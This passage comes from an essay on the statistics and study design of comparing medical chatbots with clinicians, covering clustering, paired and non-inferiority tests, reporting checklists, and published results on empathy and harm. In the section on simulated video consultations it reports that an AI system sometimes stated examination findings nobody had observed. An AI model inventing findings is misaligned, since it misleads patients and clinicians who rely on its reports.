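| 0.2 | 1.4 | 418 | 74.5–82.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 325 | 73.9–82.7% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 195 | 72.4–83.8% |

At r = 0.4, a plausible value, the ratings carry as much information as about 325 independent ratings, and the interval is a third wider. The conclusion that these raters preferred ChatGPT holds at every value of r in the table. The correction matters much more when a result is close or when each case has many ratings.

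In the diabetes study m is 36, so even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of ratings. At r = 0.05 the design effect is 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75, and the 432 ratings carry as much information as 157 independent ones. The upper limit for major flags then rises from 2.0% to roughly 3.6%. More ratings of the same cases would help little, because as m grows the effective number approaches a limit equal to the number of cases divided by r, which is 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240.

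Low agreement between raters makes the design effect smaller, but it also means that more of each score is noise, because raters are judging the same text so differently. Guo and colleagues found a single-rater agreement on overall quality of only 0.154 within the chatbot's replies, so three ratings of a reply count as about 2.3 independent ones. Agreement within the specialists' replies was 0.045, so three ratings count as about 2.8.

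A team that can pay for 600 ratings could have three raters judge each of 200 dialogues or one rater judge each of 600. If ratings of the same dialogue correlate at r = 0.4, the first plan gives the precision of 333 independent ratings and the second gives that of 600. But the second plan relies on a single rater for each dialogue, and when harms are rare, many of the dialogues marked as harmful may be false positives. A reasonable compromise is one rater for every dialogue, two more for every dialogue that the first rater marks as harmful, and two more for a random sample of the rest.

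Running the model several times on the same message is useful for measuring how much its replies vary, but the extra replies shouldn't count as new dialogues because they all come from the same case.

### Cases, raters and authors

The design effect handles one kind of cluster at a time. A comparison with clinicians usually has at least three, because some cases are harder than others, some raters are stricter, and some clinicians write better replies. A mixed-effects model estimates all of these together:

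score = overall average + source + case + rater + author + whatever is left

The source (chatbot or clinician) is a "fixed" effect because the researchers want to measure the difference between those two. Cases, raters and authors are "random" effects because the study includes only a few of the many patients, raters and clinicians to which the researchers want to generalize. The model estimates how much each group varies and widens the interval accordingly. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers use a version that works with odds instead of scores.

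Guo and colleagues included effects for case and rater in their model, but not for which specialist wrote the reply. Their estimate of the gap in overall quality, 0.78 points with an interval of 0.69 to 0.87, therefore describes these six specialists better than it describes specialists in general. The case effect can't account for differences between specialists, because it raises or lowers the scores of the chatbot's and the specialist's replies together.

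If specialists' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an average over six of them has a standard error of 0.4 ÷ √6 = 0.16. With so few specialists, the 95% interval would be about 2.6 standard errors either way, or 0.42 points, which is almost five times the published 0.09. The gap could then be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. Its direction is more certain than its size, because the chatbot's scores tended to be higher than those of each of the six specialists. If chatbot and specialist were equally good, all six comparisons would go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time.

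Six authors and 12 cases are also few for the standard corrections for clustering. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning tests of language models, notes that these corrections give intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Better versions exist, but they still use only the clusters in the sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* singles out a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly, though this needs assumptions about how much the clusters vary.

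Because one physician wrote all 100 ideal replies in the third Dartmouth test set, no method can show whether the results of a comparison with that set apply to clinicians in general or only to that physician.

Statistical models also work poorly when harms are rare. Three flags are too few to estimate the effects of cases, raters and authors, and Guo and colleagues sensibly reported their safety flags as plain counts. The best protection with such data is a design that includes many patients and many authors.

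### Testing pairs

When the model and the clinician reply to the same message, researchers should test the pairs and not two separate piles of replies. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no verdicts. Let b be the number of dialogues in which only the model reply is harmful and c the number in which only the clinician reply is. Dialogues where both are harmful, or neither, don't help to tell the two apart, so the test ignores them:

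McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two were equally harmful. For small counts, an exact version is better, which treats each of the b + c dialogues as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven.

In the urgent-care study by Zeltzer and colleagues, only the AI's advice was potentially harmful in about four visits, and only the physician's in about 13. A fair coin gives a split of 4 to 13 or worse 4.9% of the time, which just counts as statistically significant. If reviewers had attributed the harm in one of the 13 visits to the AI instead, the split would have been 5 to 12, and the probability 14%. The study covered 461 visits, and its verdict on harm depends on one of them. (The counts are also rounded and weighted, so the test is only approximate.)

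Paired tests of this kind seem to be uncommon. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies. The t-test, which compares averages, was the most common method, used in 17 of them, and McNemar's test was not among the 11 most common.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equal safety

McNemar's test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the two sources are equally harmful, and a small study rarely has enough data to do so. Suppose that in 100 dialogues, only the model's reply is harmful in four and only the clinician's in two. The difference isn't statistically significant, since six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 69% of the time. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in the model's favour to about 7 against it.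 The study therefore can't rule out that the model harms seven more patients in every hundred, which would be a disaster.

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five public chatbots on 61 questions about this common infection. The paired analysis found no overall difference in safety, but every chatbot gave some unsafe or misleading content. The paper states that finding no difference does not establish that the chatbots are equally safe.

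A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first declare a margin, the largest shortfall against the clinician that they would accept. The test then assumes that the model is worse by at least that much, and the data have to show otherwise. In practice, the team calculates a 95% interval for the model's harm rate minus the clinician's and claims non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With b and c as counts among n dialogues, the interval is approximately

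(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Four invented studies, all with a margin of two percentage points, show how the two tests can disagree.

| Dialogues | Only model harmful | Only clinician harmful | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | +2.0 (−2.8 to +6.8) | No | No |
| 784 | 16 | 16 | 0 (−1.4 to +1.4) | No | Yes |
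| 784 | 25 | 12 | +1.7 (+0.1 to +3.2) | Yes, model worse | No |
| 3,136 | 75 | 45 | +1.0 (+0.3 to +1.6) | Yes, model worse | Yes |

The first two studies both found "no significant difference", but only the larger one is evidence of similar safety. In the last result, the model is almost certainly more harmful than the clinician, but it still counts as non-inferior because the difference is within the limit the researchers had said they would accept. Readers may well disagree with that limit, so a paper should report the interval and not just the word "non-inferior".

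### How many dialogues a margin takes

The necessary sample depends on the margin and on how often only one of the two replies is harmful. Suppose that only the model's reply is harmful in 2% of dialogues and only the clinician's in another 2%, so that the two are equally dangerous overall. The team wants at most a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is worse by the full margin, which is what a one-sided 2.5% test means. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of passing this model. On the bell curve these two demands correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors:

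dialogues = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 + 0.02) ÷ margin²

A margin of two percentage points requires 7.84 × 0.04 ÷ 0.0004 = 784 dialogues. A margin of one point requires 3,136, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. At 80% power, a model exactly as safe as the clinician would still fail in one study out of five.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Only model harmful | Only clinician harmful | Margin | Dialogues |
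|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2 points | 784 |
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | 3,136 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 points | 1,960 |
| 2.25% | 1.75% | 2 points | about 1,390 |
| 1.75% | 2.25% | 2 points | about 500 |

Testing a model that is truly half a percentage point worse than the clinician takes nearly twice as many dialogues as testing an equal one, because the true difference is closer to the margin. Mistaken harm marks also increase the number needed. If raters wrongly mark only the model's reply as harmful in another 2% of dialogues, and only the clinician's in a further 2%, each share doubles to 4% and the first study needs 1,568 dialogues.

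These figures also assume that the dialogues are independent. Suppose that 20 clinicians write 40 replies each, and that verdicts on replies by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is then 2.95, so the 800 dialogues give only as much precision as 271 independent ones. Even unlimited replies from those 20 clinicians would be equivalent to no more than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent dialogues. The study could reach 784 only by recruiting more clinicians, although that is more trouble than asking a few to write more. If 196 clinicians wrote four replies each, their 784 replies would be equivalent to 682 independent ones.

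The forum study shows how easily such planning goes wrong. Ayers and colleagues aimed for 200 exchanges, assuming this would give 80% power to detect a preference of 55% against 45%. In a forced choice the two shares add up to 100%, so the task is to tell 55% from an even split, which takes about 780 independent judgments by the usual formula. The preference was so strong that the shortfall made no difference, but a study of harm is unlikely to find so large a difference.

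### Who should set the margin

Researchers can calculate a sample size from a margin, but they have to judge which margin is acceptable. At the clinic with 50,000 messages a year, a margin of two percentage points permits up to 1,000 additional harmful replies a year. If 2% of clinicians' own replies are harmful, it also permits the rate to double. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harms are and what patients get in return, such as an answer within a minute instead of after a long weekend.

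The developer shouldn't set the margin alone, since a wide one makes the study cheaper and the product easier to pass. Patients of the kind the tool will serve, the clinicians who work beside it, and the service or regulator responsible for its use have a better claim, because they would bear the harm or have to answer for it. They will find it easier to judge a number of patients than a percentage, so they could start with descriptions of three or four harms of different severity and decide how many more cases of each they would tolerate in a year. The number for deaths may be so low that no affordable comparison can test it. In that case, the researchers should report that limitation and not apply the margin for milder harms to deaths.

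The clinician should also remain the comparator for each new version of the model. If each version only has to come within a point of the previous one, the model could be five points worse after five updates even though every version passed its test.

### What to fix in advance

Dennstädt and colleagues' data gave rates of 18%, 46% or 62%, depending on which specialist answer served as the standard. A team that defines the rate after seeing such figures can choose a low or high one, perhaps without realizing it. Setting the definition beforehand in a dated public protocol helps prevent this. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*, argues that registration makes it harder to "spin" findings, and asks authors to describe any later departures from the plan.

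For a comparison with clinicians, the protocol could look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Share of dialogues where at least two of three raters expect moderate or worse harm, model minus clinician | With ten outcomes, one will probably flatter the model |
| Ties and split votes | Ties stay in the denominator; raters' first verdicts count | Dropping ties can turn a loss rate of 5% into 25% |
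| Margin | Two points, agreed with the clinic's patient panel | A margin chosen afterwards will fit the result |
| Subgroups | Messages flagged as high-risk; messages from parents about children | Twenty tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if independent |
| Model | Exact version, settings, and dates of all replies | A provider can change the model under the same name |
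| Prompts | Full text, final before the first test dialogue | Tuning a prompt on the test dialogues inflates the result |
| Exclusions | Messages with attachments; refusals and error messages stay in | Dropping failed replies hides failures |
| Funding | Who paid, who employs the raters, who can delay publication | Readers can judge the incentives |

The protocol should also allow for losses. If the team expects 5% of dialogues to be unusable for reasons unrelated to either reply, it needs to start with 826 to end up with 784. Unplanned analyses are fine if the paper labels them, because a surprising result in an unplanned subgroup is a good reason for another study.

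The researchers who tested chatbots on bacterial vaginosis say they defined their criteria before the formal scoring but did not register a protocol. That is better than no plan, but readers cannot check it without a registered protocol. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* named safety as its single primary outcome and limited its conclusions to replies from a defined period, so its results are not a permanent ranking of the chatbots.

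### CHART: what a paper should report

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a checklist for papers on chatbots that give health advice. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They found 137 such studies. Most gave too little information to identify the model being tested, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries. Over two rounds, 531 people then voted on possible items. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, settled on 12 items with 39 parts, and six journals published the result at the same time.

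Much of the checklist concerns the model and its input. Authors should report the model version, the date and place of the queries, the full prompts and how they developed them, whether they started a new chat session for each question, and all of the model's replies. They should also report who judged the replies, whether the judges were blinded, how the team chose its sample size and looked for harmful replies, and who funded the study. The CHART Collaborative defines the sample as the number of independent responses, so three ratings of one reply count as one response.

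CHART doesn't fully fit blinded comparison. Under CHART, researchers should define success using a "ground truth", preferably from clinical guidelines, but raters in a blinded comparison have only another clinician's reply to compare with the model's. The checklist also doesn't include a tie rule, a non-inferiority margin or the raters' guesses about who wrote each reply, so researchers have to add these themselves.

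One of CHART's examples shows why studies should define harm and report how often it occurs. In this invented study of 60 appendicitis cases, the chatbot gave two wrong answers, and two outside surgeons judged that one of them could have caused considerable harm. Yet the entry for harm states that the researchers detected no harmful responses. The collaborative says its examples illustrate reporting, not good method. Even a correct count of zero in 60 would leave an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of harmful responses.

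A completed checklist doesn't show that a study is good, because a paper can report all 39 parts of CHART and still rest on a dozen patients. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, and Huo and colleagues say the same of CHART.

### QUEST: how to run the rating

QUEST, which Tam and colleagues derived from their review, covers the rating itself. Its letters stand for five things raters should consider: the quality of the information, the model's understanding of the question and reasoning about it, its style of expression, the safety of the reply, and the trust a user can place in it. Each contains narrower dimensions, such as accuracy, empathy or bias, and a team picks the ones that suit its tool.

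The work has three phases. First, the team plans the evaluation by defining what the model is for, whom it affects and what would count as success, then choosing the sample, the raters and the dimensions to score. Next, the raters train, score an initial batch, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. They repeat this until they agree well enough, for example with a kappa of 0.7. Finally, the team combines the scores and compares them with automatic measures.

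Training on a small batch is good practice, but a fixed kappa is an awkward target for harm ratings because kappa can be close to zero simply because harms are rare. Repeated training rounds may also teach raters to stop reporting concerns their colleagues don't share. The final results should therefore exclude the practice batch, and raters should make their final ratings independently.

For clinical uses and for answering patients' questions, QUEST recommends at least 130 samples and six raters. Tam and colleagues found that studies of patients' questions had a median of 50 samples and three raters. QUEST took the 130 from the 75th percentile of earlier studies rather than calculating it from what a study needs to detect. If none of 130 replies is harmful, the upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is still 2.3%. In a paired comparison where exactly one of the two replies is harmful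 in 4% of dialogues, 130 dialogues give 80% power only for a margin of about five percentage points. A sample of 130 can show that one source writes clearer or kinder replies and may expose a common fault, but a claim about rare harm needs several times as many dialogues.

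## What the comparisons have found

Researchers have measured empathy more often than any other outcome. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024, all of which used questions from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher on empathy than the professionals did. The two exceptions were both in dermatology.

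### Empathy in written replies

Howcroft and colleagues pooled 13 of the studies, all of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some studies scored empathy from 1 to 5 and others from 0 to 10, so the reviewers converted every result to a common unit:

standardised difference = (chatbot's average − clinicians' average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply will score higher than a randomly chosen clinician reply 73% of the time.

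That average combines very different results:

| Patients' questions | Model | Standardised difference in empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital in Singapore | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| Posts on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| Messages to internal medicine clinics in New York | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| Questions about lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 |
| Questions about multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
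| Questions about skin conditions | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Chance explains almost none of this spread. For the nine GPT-4 studies, the published figures imply that a new study in another setting could find a difference anywhere from zero to about 2.1. The multiple sclerosis study was the only one to use a validated empathy questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for ChatGPT. It had more than 1,000 patients as raters but only four questions, so its results are precise for those four pairs of replies but a poor guide to others.

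Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Four studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, relied on Reddit. In others, a human expert checked the chatbot's replies and blocked unsafe ones before anyone rated them, so the scores partly reflect the expert's work.

None of the raters had asked the questions themselves. They were clinicians, students, lay people or patients with the same disease, and may not react as the original patient would. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from the Boston clinic study of Google's AMIE. Patients who discussed their own health with that chatbot rated its empathy considerably lower than patient actors had.

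A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02. It seems to confirm the advantage but adds little, since three of the four studies are also in the earlier review, where their differences were 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15. The fourth found almost no difference. The 1.02 is hard to reproduce, because a simple average of the four differences is about 0.6. Richter and colleagues had to estimate some missing standard deviations, which may explain the gap.

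### Errors and harm

Richter and colleagues describe several results on accuracy and safety but didn't pool them. In a German study of 100 patient questions, physicians scored GPT-4's replies 4.51 out of 5 for correctness and the human experts' replies 3.55. GPT-4 also made fewer potentially harmful suggestions than the experts, but the patients who rated the same replies couldn't tell which ones were harmful. A Chinese study of inflammatory bowel disease found no difference in accuracy between ChatGPT and gastroenterologists.

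None of the ten studies in the review reported obviously dangerous advice from a chatbot. This is weak reassurance, since even with no dangerous replies to 200 questions, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The reviewers also didn't use a formal tool to assess bias.

The most detailed early figures on harm come from ophthalmology. In *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 200 questions from an online eye care forum where ophthalmologists volunteer answers. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions under instructions to write as a human and refer patients to their ophthalmologist when it wasn't confident. Eight ophthalmologists, all co-authors of the paper, rated the replies. For each question, four rated the chatbot's reply and the other four rated the human one, giving 800 ratings for each source.

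| Ophthalmologists' judgment | GPT-3.5 | Forum ophthalmologists |
|---|---|---|
| Error of great clinical significance | 37 (4.6%) | 44 (5.5%) |
| Potentially or definitely harmful | 108 (13.5%) | 128 (16.0%) |
| Could threaten vision or cause other severe harm | 23 (2.9%) | 27 (3.4%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The chatbot's replies were 0.84 times as likely as the ophthalmologists' to seem harmful, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.07. The counts for severe harm are much smaller, so that comparison is less certain. Even if all 800 ratings per source were independent, GPT-3.5's rate of severe harm could be anywhere from half to almost one and a half times the ophthalmologists' rate. The paper gives only totals, but each reply to every question had four ratings, so the researchers could have paired the ratings by question and counted how often only the chatbot's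 reply was rated harmful.

Blinding was partly effective. The raters attributed 79% of the chatbot's replies to AI, but also 65% of the ophthalmologists'. Many apparently suspected AI regardless of who wrote the reply, which would limit any bias against the chatbot in particular.

A larger comparison in Kenya found that physicians rated the potential harm from models' replies as less serious than that from clinicians' replies. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, blinded panels of physicians scored replies from clinicians and five models to 507 descriptions of primary care cases. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less serious potential harm, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models averaged between 4.29 and 4.68.

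The clinicians' lowest score, 2.58, was for avoiding omissions, where the models scored at least 4.16. Clinicians and models were about equal at leaving out irrelevant material. Short replies that left out important steps probably explain part of the harm gap, as they may in the similar Rwandan study. However, these were written answers to case descriptions, and a clinician seeing a patient in person can add what is missing.

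### Messages from a clinic's own patients

Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (2024), tested GPT-4's draft replies to patients' messages at three internal medicine practices at NYU Langone Health in New York. The hospital's record software wrote the drafts with GPT-4 and added relevant data from the patient's record, such as recent test results or the medication list. Staff, including physicians, nurses and front-desk workers, had replied to the same patients without seeing the drafts.

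Sixteen primary care physicians rated the replies without knowing who had written them. They gave 175 ratings to 126 GPT-4 drafts and 169 ratings to 117 staff replies.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Clinic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of information, 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Communication style, 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Better than starting from a blank page | 69% | 65% |
| Average length | 91 words | 65 words |

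Only the difference in communication style was statistically significant. Of the replies they considered usable, physicians called 37% of GPT-4's empathetic, compared with 16% of the staff's. They judged most of the staff replies that scored poorly for information to be incomplete (24 of 39). Of GPT-4's 33 poorly scored replies, they judged 11 incomplete and 10 irrelevant. In some comments, physicians also criticised GPT-4 for not recognising how urgent a message was, which matters more for safety than its frequency suggests.

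The similar scores for information are weak evidence that the replies were equally good, because physicians who rated the same reply hardly agreed. The intraclass correlation was 0.11 on information and 0.01 on whether the draft was usable.

The researchers also excluded 199 of the 576 messages they reviewed, because raters would have needed outside facts such as laboratory values to judge the replies. Access to the record matters most for these messages, so the study may not show how well GPT-4 used it.

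*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* introduces Healink, a system that checks a patient's prescriptions and history before it replies, and tests it with four newer models. The study compares Healink's replies with those of physicians at a Chinese clinic chain who were answering 40 to 60 follow-up enquiries per shift. Sixteen blinded physicians scored replies to 85 enquiries, 54 of them from paediatrics.

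| Source of reply | Accuracy, 0 to 3 | Completeness, 0 to 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healink with GPT-5 | 2.49 | 2.44 | 4.93 |
| Healink with Doubao-1.8 | 2.42 | 2.36 | 4.78 |
| Healink with DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | 2.40 | 2.34 | 4.74 |
| Healink with Qwen-Max | 2.35 | 2.27 | 4.62 |
| Physicians | 2.28 | 2.05 | 4.33 |

All four versions scored higher than the physicians on both measures. The paper describes the raters' agreement as high because about 75% of cases had scores within one point of a reference score. On a four-point scale, however, two people scoring at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

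The researchers also had GPT-4-turbo, an older model, score replies to 400 enquiries. On one measure, the share of the physician's points that each AI reply covered, it scored DeepSeek above Doubao (7.33 against 7.05 out of 10), while the physicians put Doubao slightly ahead. Both ranked GPT-5 first, but the researchers reported that its lead over Doubao was 0.70 points on the automated scale and only 0.08 on the physicians' completeness scale.

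The contrast between the two leads is smaller than it looks because the scales have different ranges. The automated lead is about 8% of its scale and the physicians' lead about 3%. The paper treats the contrast as evidence that models and physicians value different things, which may be true. But the automated measure also compares each reply with what the physician wrote, so an AI reply that adds a useful warning the physician forgot gains nothing on this measure, though it should score higher with a human rater.

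### Where clinicians did better

Clinicians have also done better than chatbots in some comparisons, as the drug information centre in Hannover did against GPT-3.5. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 239 questions about autism from a Chinese consultation website. Three senior physicians compared the original physician's reply with replies from GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model. They chose the physician's reply as best in 46.9% of 717 evaluations, GPT-4's in 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's in 18.3%.

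This three-way result doesn't quite show that the physicians would beat GPT-4 alone, because GPT-4 would have won 53% of a two-way comparison if everyone who chose ERNIE Bot had preferred GPT-4 to the physician. The separate scores are easier to interpret. Physicians scored higher than GPT-4 on usefulness (3.54 against 3.40) and relevance (3.75 against 3.69), while GPT-4 scored higher on empathy (3.64 against 3.13). Their correctness scores didn't differ significantly.

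He et al. offer several possible reasons. Patients paid for these consultations, so the physicians may have tried harder than volunteers on Reddit. Many patients also asked for a specialist or local services, which a physician in China may know better than a chatbot. The questions also kept their dialect and typing errors, but the study can't show whether these affected the chatbots.

The clearest result in favour of clinicians comes from simulated video consultations. Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested AI co-clinician, a system that talks with patients by voice and watches them through the camera. Ten medical residents played patients in 20 scenarios. They held 120 consultations, 30 with AI co-clinician, 30 with each of two other AI systems, and 30 with one of three primary care physicians. The residents then scored each consultation on general qualities, such as empathy,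 and on a checklist written for that case.

| Checklist area | AI co-clinician | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (how urgently the patient needs care, and where) | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Communication and counselling | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Treatment steps | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Warning signs | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Physical examination | 51.5% | 73.2% |

The physicians' averages equalled or exceeded the AI's in every area. Unlike most studies, this one also reports how often the AI did worse. Seven checklist areas in each of 20 scenarios gave 140 comparisons. The physicians scored higher in 72 (51%), the two tied in 49, and the AI scored higher in 19. Each comparison covers one area of a consultation, so the 51% is not a rate per reply.

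Some of the failures were serious. The AI didn't properly screen a patient with depression for self-harm. It also sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the expected diagnosis.

The comparison with physicians was not blinded, because the residents who did the scoring also held the conversations and knew when they were talking to a physician. The researchers also chose scenarios in which sight and sound matter, and the physicians knew they were being compared with AI. These features probably helped the physicians, but they don't easily explain a missed question about self-harm.

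A rater's preferences also had less influence on the concrete checklist items. When two residents played the same scenario, their rankings of the physician and two of the AI systems by total checklist score nearly matched (a correlation of 0.92), but their rankings by how well the doctor had dealt with their concerns were almost unrelated (−0.06).

### Testing the explanations

Chatbots have done best on empathy and completeness in short written exchanges, and worst when they had to examine someone. The model, the length of the replies, the quality of the clinicians and the type of task could each explain part of this. They usually vary together, as these comparisons of written replies show:

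| Comparison | Model | Who wrote the human replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues, Reddit | GPT-3.5 | Unpaid volunteers | Raters strongly preferred the model |
| Bernstein and colleagues, eye forum | GPT-3.5 | Volunteer specialists | No detectable difference in errors or harm |
| Krichevsky and colleagues, Hannover | GPT-3.5 | A drug information team | Raters nearly always preferred the clinicians |
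| Small and colleagues, New York | GPT-4 | Clinic staff at work | Similar information, better style from the model |
| He and colleagues, autism | GPT-4 | Physicians on a paid site | Raters chose the physicians most often |
| *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* | GPT-5 and three others, in Healink | Busy clinic physicians | Higher scores for the models |

GPT-3.5 had very different results across the first three rows, so model generation can't fully explain the variation. Howcroft and colleagues found a larger empathy advantage for GPT-4 (1.03) than for GPT-3.5 (0.51), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The two models also answered different questions and were compared with different clinicians.

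A finding about one chatbot may not apply to another, even if both are recent. Researchers can isolate the effect of the model by having several models answer the same messages. Among the autism replies, GPT-4 scored half a point higher on empathy than ERNIE Bot, which scored about the same as the physicians. In the post-discharge study, the gap between the best and worst versions of Healink (0.31 points) was about as large as the gap between the worst version and the physicians (0.29).

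Length is hard to separate from completeness. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the human reply had about 55 words and the AI reply about 290. Three physiotherapists gave the AI reply a median of 5 out of 5 for comprehensiveness and the human reply a median of 2. With only one pair of replies, we can't tell whether they valued the extra content or just the extra effort it suggested.

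One study in the empathy review compared clinicians' replies to plastic surgery patients with full and brief ChatGPT replies. The full replies scored significantly higher on empathy than the clinicians' replies, but the brief ones did not. This suggests that length matters, though the study was small and could have missed a real advantage for the brief replies.

*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) compared replies of similar length. Danish therapists and a version of Llama 3.1 answered five invented messages from patients in an online therapy programme. The therapists had up to 30 minutes per message and used a median of 18. Their replies had a median length of 1,587 characters, and Llama's had 1,674. Fifty-four clinicians rated the replies blind and scored overall quality almost identically, at 4.00 for Llama and 3.96 for the therapists.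 Llama still led on empathy, but by only 0.23 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.50 points for ChatGPT in the Reddit study.

The chatbot may have lost most of its advantage in this comparison because the therapists wrote longer replies, because they had more time than most clinicians, or because the model was an older one, compressed to run on the researchers' own computers. Five messages are too few to represent online therapy. Some raters found Llama's replies generic and at times excessively empathetic, so more warmth may not always make a better reply.

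The **quality of the human replies** probably matters a good deal. According to Howcroft and colleagues, clinicians replied to their own patients with access to the records in only two of their 15 studies. In Small's study, the standardised difference in empathy was 0.48 in the chatbot's favour. In the other, a dermatology study, it was 0.99 in the clinicians' favour. The simple average for the other 11 pooled studies is 1.1 in the chatbot's favour.

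This fits the view that many comparisons used weak human replies, but two studies can't establish it, especially since they also differ in specialty and model. A direct test would compare the same model's replies with those of hurried and unhurried clinicians to the same messages, and none of these studies did that.

Whole consultations are harder for a chatbot than single replies because it has to find out what is wrong before it can give good advice. Blinded experts preferred GPT-5.2's single turns to those of human therapists, but in Shah's study, physicians outperformed AI co-clinician over whole consultations. The bowel disease study found a similar pattern, with ChatGPT matching the gastroenterologists on empathy overall but doing worse on excerpts from consultations with several turns.

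However, Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI systems equalled or outperformed clinicians in whole text consultations. The difficulty in their own study may therefore have come more from the video and the physical examination than from the length of the conversation. Researchers can test this by running the same system by video and by text, as in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), which compares a video version of AMIE with a text version and with primary care physicians.

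The way raters score a consultation can also change the result. Shah's study separates this effect from other causes because the same residents scored the same consultations in two ways. On general ratings, AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians, with 82% against 90% for the management plan. On the checklists, it trailed them by about 20 points on treatment steps and warning signs. Most comparisons of written replies use only general ratings, so chatbots may have done well in them partly because nobody listed beforehand what a good reply to each message had to ask or mention.

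## What a low rate can and cannot show about safety

A chatbot isn't shown to be safe just because raters judge its reply worse than the clinician's at only 2% of reply points. Many readers would conclude that it is safe, roughly by inferring that its replies are rarely worse, that they therefore rarely harm patients, and that patients can therefore use the chatbot on their own. Raters' mistakes weaken the first inference, and the other two need evidence that a comparison of replies doesn't provide.

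### When both replies are wrong

Two equally dangerous replies count as a tie, so a study needs a joint table as well as a worse-than-clinician rate. The more often clinicians make mistakes, the more danger ties can hide. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI tool at 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers assessed the notes clinicians wrote before the AI gave any advice. They found safety concerns in 547 of 1,469 consultations (37%), and in 137 (9%) the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. A model that copied these notes exactly would have a worse-than-clinician rate of zero but would still put patients at risk of severe or life-threatening harm in 9% of consultations.

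Raters may also overlook advice that both replies leave out. If only one reply tells a parent to take a feverish newborn to hospital, the rater can spot the omission by comparing the two, but if neither does, the rater has to think of that advice unprompted.

### Rare harms and tidy test cases

If no severe harm occurs in 300 dialogues, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. Adding more dialogues helps only if they resemble what people will type. For *First, do NOHARM*, specialists approved ten variants of each of 100 cases, which had changes such as an extra item in the medical history that shouldn't affect the advice. All the models did worse on the variants. A good score on a tidy case may therefore overstate how well a model handles the same medical problem in a messier message.

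Studies can also exclude people whom a product can't. In the Boston clinic study of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Two patients passed the screening because their charts gave another reason for the visit, but during the chat one raised a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health problem. The researchers removed both from the study, but a public chatbot would have had to answer them.

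### Raters who never met the patient

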